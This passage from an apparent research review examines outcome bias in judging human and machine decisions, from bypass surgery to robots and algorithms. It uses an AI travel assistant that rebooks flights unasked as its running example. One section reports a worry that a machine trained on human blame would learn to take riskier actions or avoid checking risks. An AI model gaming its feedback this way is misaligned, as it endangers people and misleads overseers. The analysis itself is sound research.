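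Across all four groups, 67 of the 111 students did not change their answers, but 38 of the 44 who did moved in the direction of the result. Only one of those 38 gave the result as a reason for her opinion of the classmate. Many, especially those who read about losses, criticized the classmate for choosing a deck whose mix of colours nobody knew, which was a fair criticism but applied equally after a win.

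### Deciding for someone else

Aiyer and colleagues repeated the heart bypass cases with 692 people recruited online. Each person read one version, in which either the physician or the patient decided to go ahead with the operation, and rated the decision from −3 to 3.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

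The physician scored no higher than the patient when the operation succeeded, and scored lower only when it failed. The 1988 students showed a similar pattern, with a gap between success and failure of 0.80 points for physicians and 0.48 for patients. Ratings also varied much more after a failure (standard deviation 1.47) than after a success (0.81).

These effects are larger than the 1988 ones for the same cases, although d values from the two designs aren't directly comparable. One possible reason is that Aiyer and colleagues had everyone answer four questions about the story before rating it, including whether the operation had succeeded. They acknowledge that the questions may have drawn attention to the result or led participants to think it was supposed to matter.

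An assistant that rebooks a flight is in a position similar to the physician's, because someone else bears the consequences of its choice. If the pattern carries over, people would give the assistant no more credit for a rebooking that works than they would give the traveller for making the same change herself, and they would criticize it more for one that turns out badly.

One reason for doubt is that the story never mentions, in either version, whether the patient agreed. When asked to explain their ratings, 45 of the people who read about the physician raised ethical concerns, mainly that the patient should have had the right to decide. They included 29 of the roughly 175 people who read that the operation failed and 16 of the roughly 175 who read that it succeeded. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests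 that people notice missing permission more readily after a bad result. Similarly, a traveller stuck at the airport might sincerely complain that the assistant never asked her, even though she would not have raised the matter if she had arrived on time.

These objections could also explain much of the extra penalty. If each of the 29 objectors marked the decision down by about 2.7 points, that would account for the whole gap between physician and patient after failure. In Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, where the patient had asked for advice, ratings of the physician's surgical decisions fell by about 2.9 points after a failure, compared with 5.0 in the second experiment, where the story did not mention consent. The smaller drop fits the idea that missing consent adds to the penalty, though the two experiments' instructions differed in other ways.

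People may also judge the patient leniently because he is the one who died, which would make his score unusually high even if they were no harsher than usual towards those who act for others. A physician also has training, a licence and a patient who came for help, while an assistant acting unasked may have none of these.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants how responsible the decision-maker was. Ratings were higher after a success (6.0 out of 7) than after a failure (5.5), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Participants may have taken "responsible" to mean something closer to deserving credit.

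### People who say results should not count

Nearly all the students who were asked in the 1988 study said that results were irrelevant, but most online participants disagreed. Aiyer and colleagues asked them whether one should take the outcome into account when evaluating the decision, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average answer was about 4.3. Only 44 people, or 6%, answered 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), a difference of d = 0.64. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

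The difference between the two samples may come from when the question was asked. The students had just rated a series of cases, many of them identical except for the ending, which made the purpose of the experiment fairly obvious. In the fourth experiment, many students admitted that they had been biased and had not thought about the role of results until they saw the questions at the end. The online participants had read one story with one ending. A user looking at one failed rebooking is more like the online participants, and may see nothing wrong with judging the decision by its result, whether or not that is a mistake.

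Some online participants may also have taken "decision" to include its result, but that can't explain why the 44 and the students judged decisions by their results after rejecting that standard.

Aiyer and colleagues tested another possible cause of outcome bias by asking participants whether most people would have gone ahead with the operation. Participants thought so slightly more after a success (4.04 out of 5) than after a failure (3.78), and in an exploratory analysis this difference accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. Someone whose rebooking failed may come to think that no sensible person would have made the change.

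### When the worse decision works

The experiments above compared equally good decisions, so they cannot show whether a good result can lead people to rate a worse decision above a better one. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 people in the United States a version of the bypass story, varying both the risk and the outcome. One group read that the operation kills 8% of patients and that it succeeded. The other read that it kills 2% and that the patient died. The benefits were the same, so the physician who operated at a 2% risk made the better decision. That decision received an average rating of 0.88 on the scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.66 for the riskier one. About four weeks later, the same people rated the same versions again, and the averages were 1.04 and 1.64.

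This is the clearest case in these experiments of people rating a worse decision higher because it worked. But each participant saw only one percentage, and 2% may not sound especially low with nothing to compare it to. The 0.78-point gap is smaller than the 1.36 points Aiyer and colleagues found for physicians, possibly because some participants gave credit for the lower risk.

Neither physician was reckless. The patient could expect to live 13.8 more years on average with an 8% risk of dying in surgery and 14.7 with a 2% risk, both much better than the ten he would have without the operation. The outcome outweighed a modest difference between two good decisions, but it might not outweigh the difference between checking the fare rules and ignoring them.

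Toubia and colleagues also gave a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, each participant's replies to other parts of the survey and had it answer as that person would. These simulated participants rated the physician's decision favourably in both versions, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two. A company that tested its assistant on simulated users like these could miss outcome bias.

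*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) compared poor decisions that turned out well with sound ones that turned out badly. Its scenarios come closer to the two middle rows of the flight table, where a careful rebooking fails and a careless one succeeds. In one story, a student goes to a party two days before an important exam, stays until the early hours, revises for most of the next day and passes. In another, a student stuck in traffic on the way to an exam gets out and walks as fast as he can, but arrives too late to take it. Participants rated such decisions from 1 (poor) to 6 (excellent).

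Among 157 French students who rated ten scenarios, poor decisions that worked scored almost the same as sound ones that failed (0.11 points higher), although the sound ones should have scored much higher. In a second study, 104 adults rated 24 scenarios, and the poor decisions that worked scored 0.77 points higher. The second study had more scenarios and older participants, and either might explain the larger gap.

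People also varied widely. In the second study, one participant favoured the lucky decisions by more than four points on the six-point scale, while another favoured the sound ones by 1.5. Each person's answers were fairly consistent across scenarios, so these differences were not just noise. Two users could therefore judge the assistant quite differently after the same failed rebooking.

Berthet's scenarios are a weaker test of bias because they give no odds. Passing the exam is some evidence that the first student was already well prepared, so a reader could reasonably think better of the decision to go to the party. The labels "poor" and "sound" are also Berthet's own, and participants never rated the decisions without knowing the results.

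Baron and Hershey describe a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about another nurse's careless work, such as leaving a bed rail down. Learning that the patient had fallen out of bed made the nurses think a fall had been more likely and hold their colleague more responsible. They may have had good reason to infer something from the fall, such as that the patient slept badly and the colleague should have known it. But a careless nurse whose patient slept soundly was also judged less harshly, as the careless assistant is when the ticket happens to be flexible.

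### Decisions with real consequences

Some of the research that Aiyer and colleagues review suggests that people are no more careful to avoid outcome bias when something depends on their judgment than when they rate a stranger on a scale. In experiments by König-Kersting and co-workers, the results of risky investments affected how much people trusted the financial agents involved, even though chance alone determined those results. Professional basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it provides little evidence about the strategy. When researchers sent journal reviewers two versions of a forged manuscript, identical except for the findings, the reviewers more often recommended publishing the one with positive findings.

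People also give decisions credit for results that the decisions did not cause. Lewis and Simmons, in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, asked 403 people to imagine holding tickets in a 100-ticket raffle for a $200 gift card and paying $10 for ten more. This was a good buy, since the ten extra tickets were worth $20 on average. In one version they started with 60 tickets and won with one of those. In the other they started with 30 and lost. The extra tickets made no difference to the result in either version, but participants rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7 when they won and 3.18 when they lost.

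These people rated a purchase they imagined making themselves, so the finding applies only loosely to an assistant. But similar situations are common. An assistant might pay for fast-track security on a morning when there is no queue. The traveller may think the money well spent if her trip goes smoothly, but the same purchase may annoy her if her flight is cancelled, although it had nothing to do with the cancellation.

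Lewis and Simmons think that people anticipate these feelings and act on them in advance. In a laboratory study, 158 participants decided whether to type "ab" dozens of times to improve their chances of winning small prizes, and the researchers held one of the draws for real. For a $5 gift card, typing would raise the chance either from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97%. Both improvements are 12 percentage points and worth the same amount of money. Yet across all the prizes, the odds that participants agreed to type were about 3.5 times as high when they would probably win anyway.

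If users decide in the same way what to let an assistant do, they may be most willing to approve its help on trips that are likely to go well anyway. A traveller with a tight connection and poor prospects would be more reluctant to let it rebook, despite having just as much to gain.

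## Scenario experiments in which the decision-maker is a machine

Several research teams have run similar experiments in which a machine makes or advises on the decision, and their findings seem to conflict. Good results raised a machine's ratings in some experiments, but in one, people blamed a robot less when its action caused harm than when it caused none. Much of the disagreement arises because being responsible for a result, deserving blame for it and having decided badly are separate things, and no two teams measured quite the same one.

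### Credit for a crash avoided

The largest effect comes from a study of an AI driving assistant. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car has priority. The driver's car has an assistant that can warn the driver, either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The versions differ in whether the assistant is active and whether the driver crashes. Each participant read one version and then rated statements about who was responsible on a slider from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

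When the assistant was active, participants held it more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash, by 86 points on the 200-point scale (d = 1.64). The driver's rating differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. After a crash, participants held the assistant 68 points less responsible than the driver, but after an avoided crash they held the two about equally responsible. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. The largest effect Aiyer and colleagues found for human decision-makers was smaller (d = 1.10), on a question about decision quality.

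Longin and colleagues tested the crash and the escape in separate stages, with a different group of people in each, so they did not randomly assign participants to an outcome. This is a weakness, but it probably doesn't explain the result. The two groups' ratings of the inactive assistant differed by only 4 points. If the escape group had simply been more generous towards machines, it should have rated the inactive assistant higher too.

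A more serious problem is that an unbiased judge could give much the same answers. A warning makes a crash less likely, so if the driver avoids the other car, the warning probably helped. If the driver crashes anyway, the warning didn't help, but it didn't cause the crash either. So it is reasonable to give the assistant a large share of the responsibility for the escape and a small share for the accident. Neither rating measures whether giving the warning was a good decision, which it presumably was in both cases.

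The comparison also applies poorly to an assistant that acts on its own. In the flight example, the assistant makes the booking, and that action would lead as directly to a night at the airport as to an on-time arrival. The traveller can't divide the blame between the assistant and a driver, though she may blame herself for giving the assistant access.

Longin and colleagues offer other explanations. One is that people generally give advisers more credit for good results than blame for bad ones, a pattern that Palmeira and colleagues found for human advisers in 2015 and called the other-serving bias. Another is that people may need to see an intention behind an act to blame someone for it, but not to praise it. Bahrami suggests in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame it.

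Participants were also inconsistent about the assistant, mostly describing it as a tool yet dividing responsibility between it and the driver. In a follow-up, Longin and colleagues removed the AI label and told 194 people about an ordinary warning device. This time, whether the device was active made no reliable difference to how much responsibility people assigned to anyone. The follow-up included only the crash, so it can't show whether an ordinary device would also get a large share of the credit for an escape.

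### A robot that gets lucky

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, came closer to varying luck alone. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield. The fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. In a dry season, the pollution is severe and many people in the area fall seriously ill. In a rainy season, the rain dilutes it and nobody's health suffers. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that, in the wording of an earlier draft, "can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't.

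The scenario had 12 versions, and each of the 513 participants read one. They rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it to happen.

Whether Jarvis knew about the risk mattered most, accounting for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained. When Jarvis knew, average blame was above the middle of the scale for the employee, the company and the robot. The weather on its own accounted for about 0.2%, but that figure averages opposite effects. When harm followed, people tended to blame the employee and the company more, at least if Jarvis had not known about the risk, but they blamed the robot less.

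Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. The evidence for it is borderline. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The drop in blame for the robot had a p-value of 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it didn't. When people fell ill, participants were also less inclined to say the robot had known about the pollution (p = 0.053). Only 181 people read about the robot, or about 45 per version.

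Different people read the two versions and both differences point the same way, so it is fair to combine them, and a standard method gives a p-value of about 0.008. But Stuart and Kneer hadn't predicted the effect. They noticed it among many comparisons, some of which would look odd by chance. There is much stronger evidence (p < 0.001) for the more modest finding that the outcome affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the others. The usual tendency to blame people more when things go badly did not carry over to the robot, whether or not it reversed.

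Stuart and Kneer think the most likely explanation is that people want someone to answer for serious harm. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes damage and no human seems to be at fault. If many people are ill, blaming the robot might excuse the humans behind it, so participants hold back from blaming it and keep looking for a person to blame. When nobody is ill, there is no harm to answer for, and they can blame the robot freely.

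In the earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer make two further suggestions. People may use blame to teach, so they would correct the robot after a near miss, but after real harm they would turn to the human whose behaviour they think was the true cause. People may also use blame to make an example of someone, which doesn't work on machines, because unplugging one robot in public doesn't deter the others. Stuart and Kneer note that the second suggestion doesn't explain why blame was so high when there was no harm.

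One case in the experiment resembles the flight assistant that skips the fare check and gets away with it. A robot recklessly spreads fertilizer that it knows pollutes the water, and the rain is good luck. Participants gave the robot no credit for that luck. In the bypass experiment of Toubia and colleagues, by contrast, people rated a riskier operation above a safer one because the patient lived. The results may differ because blaming someone for endangering the neighbours is not the same as judging how good a decision was. The neighbours also gained nothing from the fertilizer, whereas a traveller benefits when an unchecked rebooking works.

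#### Blame as a training signal

Stuart and Kneer worry about machines that learn from what people tell them. Suppose people give a robot 5 points of blame for a knowing risk that comes to nothing and 4 points for one that makes people ill. These numbers are invented, but their order matches the experiment. An action with a 10% chance of harm then brings the robot 4.9 points of blame on average, and an action with a 90% chance brings 4.1. A robot trained to avoid blame would learn to choose the more dangerous action.

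The robot would learn this only when every option carried a known risk. If it also had a harmless option that drew no blame, it would learn to choose that. But knowledge had a much larger effect on blame, and this creates another bad incentive. People blamed Jarvis far less for a risk it didn't know about, so a machine trained on their blame would benefit from remaining ignorant. For example, an assistant could avoid learning that a ticket might lose its value by not looking up the fare rules.

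People might be less lenient if they knew the machine could easily have checked. The story leaves out whether Jarvis could have found out about the pollution. An older experiment by Van der Woerdt and Haselager, which Stuart and Kneer describe, suggests that this would matter. People blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability.

#### Whether people mean it when they blame a robot

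Most participants in these experiments will say how much blame a robot deserves, though many philosophers think the question makes no sense because a robot can't feel guilt or understand why it was wrong. In work by the psychologist Bertram Malle and co-workers, roughly 60–70% of participants were comfortable blaming a machine for breaking a moral rule.

To check whether people were speaking loosely, Stuart and Kneer showed participants the story again and offered weaker descriptions, such as that Jarvis merely "had information" about the pollution. People were no more likely to prefer these for the robot than for the employee. In a companion experiment with 347 people, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart found that participants blamed an AI system more the more reckless and sophisticated it seemed to them. A user may therefore blame her assistant more if she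 thinks of it as a capable planner than if she thinks of it as a simple tool.

### Police decisions made with an algorithm

Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness*, found that a good result improves people's view of a decision made with a machine about as much as one made by a human alone. They gave 642 people in the UK a story about a police officer who relies either on personal knowledge and experience or on a new algorithm. In one story, a sergeant sees some men behaving suspiciously and decides to stop and search them, and the search either turns up items that could be used in a crime or finds nothing. In the other, an inspector sends extra officers to a crime hotspot, which leaves fewer for other areas, and the extra officers either cut crime by 16% or make no difference.

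Participants rated how much they trusted the decision and how fair and unbiased they thought it was. Hobson and colleagues combined the answers into scores that average zero across all participants. The table shows scores averaged over the two stories.

| How the officer decided | Trust after success | Trust after failure | Fairness after success | Fairness after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 0.40 | −0.09 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
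| Algorithm | 0.06 | −0.38 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Success raised trust by 0.48 for the officer's own judgment and by 0.44 for the algorithm. It raised fairness by 0.18 and 0.24, respectively. Neither difference between officer and algorithm was statistically significant. Overall, the outcome had a moderate effect on trust (d of about 0.57) and a small effect on fairness (about 0.28). Hobson and colleagues had expected the outcome to matter more when an algorithm was involved, but it didn't. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, report a similar pattern with money at stake.

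When the decision concerned a whole neighbourhood, people trusted the algorithm much less than the inspector's own judgment, whatever the result. For a single stop and search, they trusted the two equally. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public already worries about human prejudice in stop and search, so a machine may look no worse.

Like Berthet's scenarios, the stories don't give the likelihood of each outcome, so these results are weaker evidence of outcome bias than they appear. An officer whose search turns up suspicious items probably had some grounds for it, and a fall in crime suggests that the inspector picked the right area. The same reasoning could even apply to fairness, since a search that finds nothing is more likely to have started from prejudice.

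An officer also made the decision to act in every story, and the questions were about that decision. So the experiment compared two ways of informing a person and did not test how people judge a machine that acts unasked.

The most useful finding for AI assistants is that, among participants who had read about the algorithm, those who saw it succeed were more willing to support the police using algorithms in general (0.22 against −0.03). The result made no such difference among those who had read about an officer's own judgment, though the gap between the two patterns was borderline (p = 0.053). Further analysis suggested that the success raised support by making the decision seem more trustworthy. One search or one quiet neighbourhood is very little evidence about a technology, yet it shifted people's willingness to extend its use. Similarly, a traveller whose assistant's first unasked rebooking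 goes well might let it handle her hotels and visas too.

### Judging machines "by their outcomes"

The best-known claim in this field, that people judge "humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes", comes from *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021). The book covers dozens of experiments with nearly 6,000 people in the United States. Each scenario has a human version and a machine version, and 150 to 200 people rated each one.

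One set of scenarios is better for studying outcome bias than the others because it gives the odds. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success, or save half the town for certain. On average, 5,000 people survive either way. In one version, the decision-maker tries to save everyone and fails, and many people die. In another, the attempt succeeds. In a third, the decision-maker takes the certain option.

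| What happened | How people compared the algorithm with the politician |
|---|---|
| Tried to save everyone and failed | Liked the algorithm much less, and thought its action more harmful and less moral |
| Tried to save everyone and succeeded | Liked the algorithm much less, thought its action less moral, and were less willing to hire or promote it |
| Saved half for certain | Rated the two about equally |

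Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a forest fire and a hurricane and got similar results.

People therefore rated the algorithm lower for taking the risk, even when it succeeded. Judging machines by their outcomes doesn't easily explain this, since saving the whole town was the best possible outcome. Nor does the explanation that people quickly lose confidence in algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, because the successful algorithm made none. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people expect a politician to try to save everyone and give credit for the attempt, but see a machine that tries and fails as defective.

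These comparisons do not measure outcome bias directly, because they compare the algorithm with the politician within each outcome rather than comparing success with failure. If the politician's lead over the algorithm were the same after success and after failure, the outcome would have affected judgments of both equally.

#### Where the claim comes from

In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo explains that people judge how wrong a machine's action is almost entirely by its harm, while they judge a human's action as more wrong when harm and intention occur together. This finding comes from a statistical model that covers many scenarios. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each action was, and the model predicts the wrongness rating from the other two.

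Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, fitted the same kind of model to answers from 625 people in the UK. They used nine scenarios, all but one from the book, and mostly found the same pattern with smaller effects. With every rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1, their model is:

- For a human: wrongness = 0.16 + 0.20 × harm + 0.37 × intention + 0.23 × harm × intention
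- For a machine: wrongness = 0.20 + 0.33 × harm + 0.22 × intention + 0.16 × harm × intention

Putting the highest harm rating into each formula shows how the two differ.

| Case | Predicted wrongness, human | Predicted wrongness, machine |
|---|---|---|
| Very harmful, entirely accidental | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Very harmful, entirely intentional | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People excuse accidental harm much more readily when a human causes it than when a machine does, but they judge deliberate harm by either about equally. If the same holds for AI assistants, a traveller would be harder on the software than on a human assistant when a careful rebooking goes wrong by bad luck.

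The "outcome" in this model is a rating of harm by the same person who rates the wrongness. The researchers didn't vary the outcome of the same decision, and Zhang and colleagues used only the failed version of the tsunami rescue. Harm ratings can also depend on who made the decision. In the book's version of the failed rescue, people judged the algorithm's action more harmful than the politician's, although the story described the same devastation. People who already disapprove of machines making such decisions may give them higher ratings for both harm and wrongness, which would make harm look more important than it is.

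Zhang and colleagues also told some participants that the machine, called Alice, could plan and act, an ability psychologists call agency, and told others that it could not. They varied whether they described Alice as having feelings, too. At a typical rating of intention (0.2), moving harm from the bottom of the scale to the top raised predicted wrongness by 0.38 for a machine with little agency, 0.28 for one with more agency, and 0.25 for a human. The descriptions of feelings made no consistent difference.

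AI agents that plan and book trips are closer to the second machine than to the warning systems and robots in the older studies. People may therefore judge them more like human assistants, including by what the agents seem to have intended.

### Blame for doing nothing

People may judge a machine's inaction differently from a human's. In a 2015 experiment by Malle and co-workers, a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side track, where it would kill one. People blamed the repairman more for switching the train and the robot more for not switching it.

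Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found a slight difference in the same direction, too small to rule out chance. The effect was stronger in a later version where the person on the track was a relative of the one pulling the lever.

If the pattern is real, an assistant that foresees a missed connection and does nothing might attract more criticism than a human secretary who did the same. But people generally preferred caution in the human experiments in the previous section, and in the tsunami scenario the algorithm was judged most favorably relative to the politician when it took the certain option. A choice between four deaths and one is also a poor model for a choice between acting and asking, because the robot in the mine has no time to ask anybody and nobody would object that the miners hadn't approved the switch.

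### Who else could take the blame

The stories also differ in whom a reader could blame besides the machine. The car story has a driver, and a farming company uses the fertilizer robot, but the tsunami story includes no one responsible for the algorithm. If Stuart and Kneer are right that people hold back from blaming a robot in order to find a responsible human, readers should blame a machine less when the story includes such a human. This would reconcile the results of the fertilizer and tsunami stories, but nobody has tested it by comparing versions of the same story with and without a human.

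Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame* that the more people blamed one party to an interaction, the less they blamed the other, whether the parties were humans or machines. Agents who broke a norm received more blame than those who kept to it, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that when the result was good, people judged handing a task to a machine similarly to handing it to a human.

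*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm from generative AI, describes the earlier research as mixed. One experiment found that people blamed an automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, while another found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested. People's views on who should pay may also differ from their views on who is to blame. In one study, people held both the developers and the users of a machine responsible for harm but expected the developers to pay more.

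The traveller could blame several parties for a failed rebooking, including the airline, the company that makes the assistant and herself. If she blames the company, she will cancel her subscription even if she gives the assistant itself a low blame rating.

The seriousness of the harm may also matter. Stuart and Kneer mention research by Hong, who found that people blamed AI drivers more than human ones for the same accidents, and that the difference grew with the amount of harm. This is nearly the opposite of the inverse outcome effect. Stuart and Kneer suggested that the inverse outcome effect might disappear when the harm is purely financial. Most mistakes an assistant can make with flights and hotels cause only financial harm, so the fertilizer result may not apply to them.

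### Stories about AI agents that choose their own methods

The scenario closest to unrequested action is in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). A typical user tells an AI system to make money, and the system chooses to do so by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty people rated both parties on scales of up to 100. They thought the AI system could foresee the result much better than the user could (68 against 38), and that the losses would have been much less likely without the AI system than without the user.

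This shows that people can separate what a user asked for from what a system decided to do. But the story has only one ending, so it can't test for outcome bias. A useful second version would keep the hacking the same but have the bank block the transfers before anyone lost money. People who judged only the quality of the decision would rate the system equally badly in both versions.

Adding a condition in which the same decision turns out well would also improve most of the recent work. Meier and colleagues varied whether an agent broke a norm, and the mock-juror study used cases in which harm had already occurred. Both designs are good for finding out who gets blamed for a bad result, but neither was built to show whether the decision-maker would have avoided blame if the outcome had been better.

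### The studies compared

The comparison below covers what each team changed, what it asked participants and how the outcome affected their answers. Only the tsunami story gives exact odds, and no team compared a well-checked machine decision that failed with an unchecked one that succeeded.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What people rated | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longin and colleagues, 746 people | Crash or escape, in separate stages; assistant active or inactive; voice or vibration | Responsibility, blame or praise | Active assistant 86 points more responsible for an escape than for a crash; driver's rating almost unchanged |
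| Stuart and Kneer, 513 people | Harm or no harm, decided by the weather; knowledge of the risk; employee, company or robot | Wrongness, blame, knowledge, desire | Knowledge mattered most; robot received less blame when harm followed, on borderline evidence |
| Hobson and colleagues, 642 people | Success or failure; officer's judgment or algorithm; one search or a whole area | Trust, fairness, support for police algorithms | Success raised trust and fairness about equally for both |
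| Hidalgo and colleagues, tsunami story, 150–200 people per version | Failed gamble, successful gamble or certain option; politician or algorithm | Harm, morality, liking, willingness to hire or promote | Politician ahead after either gamble; little difference for the certain option |
| Zhang and colleagues, 625 people | Human or machine; machine's described agency and feelings | Wrongness, harm, intention | Rated harm counted for more with machines, less so when they had more agency; no change of ending |
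| Meier and colleagues | Norm broken or kept; human or machine | Blame | Breaking a norm raised blame about equally for both |
| *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 people | Nothing; each person rated both the user and the AI system | Causality, blame, foreseeability | AI system better able to foresee the loss than the user; only a harmful ending |

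## Experiments in which people worked with a machine or had money at stake

People who read about a crash or a polluted river lose nothing themselves. In other experiments, participants did a task with a machine's help or had earnings that depended on someone's decision, and then rated the machine or set that person's pay. They were closer to the position of the traveller who spends the night at the airport. These experiments also let researchers follow one person through dozens of results and measure reactions in money as well as opinions.

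In all these experiments, the machine gave advice or did a job that a person had handed to it. It never acted unasked, so nobody could object that it lacked permission. The findings concern how people respond to good and bad results when a machine is involved, and they are only indirect evidence of how people judge an assistant that acts without being asked.

### Rewards for an investment that depended on chance

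Ismagilova and Ploner ran the cleanest test of outcome bias among these experiments. One participant, the principal, gave money to another, the agent. The agent could invest 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it in a risky asset, or let an algorithm choose the amount. The asset made a 250% profit one time in three and otherwise lost the whole investment. Its average gain was 16.7% (⅓ × 250% − ⅔ × 100%), so investing was favourable on average even though it lost money two times in three.

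The principal kept the proceeds. The agent received a fixed payment, which the principal could raise or cut by up to 50 points. Half of the 400 principals set this reward before learning the investment's result, and the other half afterwards. Both groups knew how much the agent had invested and whether the algorithm had chosen the amount. Chance determined the rest, so the principal could learn nothing about the agent from the result. Most of the machine scenarios did not meet this condition.

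Ismagilova's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Human technology interaction*, which describes the experiment in full, reports an average reward of 20.6 points when the principal did not know the result. Knowing that the result was a success raised the reward by 11.8 points, and knowing that it was a failure lowered it by 9.2. Since the margins of error are several points wide, these principals gave about as much undeserved credit as undeserved blame, as the parents in Damnjanović and colleagues' study did.

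The regression in the thesis also gives the average reward for agents who chose the amount themselves and for those who used the algorithm.

| Who chose the amount | Result unknown | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 22.0 | 33.5 | 13.8 |
| The algorithm | 19.3 | 31.4 | 9.0 |

The gap between success and failure was 19.7 points for agents who chose for themselves and 22.4 for agents who used the algorithm, and the difference between those gaps was not statistically significant. But the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, because the margins of error on these comparisons are 10 to 15 points. The algorithm was also unusual in that it picked at random from the amounts people had invested in an earlier session, so on average it was as cautious as they were.

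Some smaller groups produced unusual results. When an agent staked everything on their own judgment and lost, principals took away an average of 17.5 points, but when the algorithm staked everything and lost, they gave an average of 13.3. This is weak evidence of leniency towards people who use machines, because only 32 principals in the whole experiment had an agent who staked everything, and at the 75% level principals did take points away when the algorithm's investment failed.

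Rewards are an imperfect measure of how principals judge a decision. A principal who has just made a large profit may want to share it without thinking that the agent chose well. Whatever the principal's reason, the agent's pay goes up or down with luck.

Agents did not seem to prepare for this. They used the algorithm about as often when they knew the principal would see the result (50%) as when they knew the principal would not (52%). They also invested about the same share of the money in both cases, 43% on average. These agents did not become more cautious, although the earlier arithmetic suggested that penalties for bad results would push an assistant's maker towards doing nothing. Ismagilova suggests that the rewards may have been too small to affect their choices. A company that stands to lose customers has a stronger reason to respond.

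### Delegating to a machine that fails

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl asked whether people who hand a task to a machine are punished less when the task goes wrong. In a German university laboratory, 149 people had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles. Each participant then decided whose answers would determine another person's bonus. They could use their own answers or delegate, to another participant in one group and to an algorithm in the other. The algorithm made mistakes as often as the people in the room did, and participants saw a chart of its record before choosing. The computer then drew one puzzle at random, and the other person got the bonus only if the chosen answer to that puzzle was right.

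The people who stood to receive the bonus could add up to 40 points to the decision-maker's pay or subtract up to 40 from it, with ten points worth one euro.

| Group | Own work, good result | Delegated, good result | Own work, bad result | Delegated, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could delegate to a person | 20.3 | 20.9 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Could delegate to the algorithm | 23.8 | 27.0 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

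After a bad result, participants who had used the algorithm received 4.4 points more than those who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). Participants who had used another person's answers had no such advantage. After a good result, the difference was not statistically significant in either group. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people evade punishment.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Users of the algorithm also received 3.2 points more after a good result (p = 0.106). That advantage is similar in size to the one after a bad result, although only the latter was statistically significant. The claim that machines offer more protection than people depends on comparing delegation to the algorithm with delegation to a person. After a bad result, the advantage of delegating was 3.5 points larger for the algorithm, but the published p-values imply that a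 difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The effect of the result is much larger. In every pairing, people received 13 to 15 points more after a good result than after a bad one. Some of that difference could be reasonable for people who relied on their own work, because a wrong answer suggests that they were poor at the puzzles and should have delegated. But everyone had seen the algorithm's error rate, so one wrong answer from it revealed nothing new about the choice to use it. People who used it still received 14 points less when it failed.

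Participants saw all four combinations of choice and result at once and filled in an amount for each, without knowing which had occurred. The computer then applied the amount that matched. Seeing the cases side by side usually encourages people to be consistent, yet the gap remained. Because participants didn't know the result when they answered, this experiment is closer to a scenario with real payments than to judging someone after a real disappointment.

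In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers repaid less often when a lender had delegated the lending decision than when the lender had made it personally, and the drop was larger when the delegate was an algorithm. Borrowers attributed this to the lender's lack of effort and involvement. The experiment was about how the lender had decided, so it is not a test of outcome bias. But it suggests that people's leniency towards someone who uses a machine depends on what they expected of that person.

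In both experiments, participants judged a person who had used a machine. This is more like a client judging a travel agent whose software rebooked the client's trip than a traveller judging her own AI assistant.

### Ratings of a robot that gave everyone the same advice

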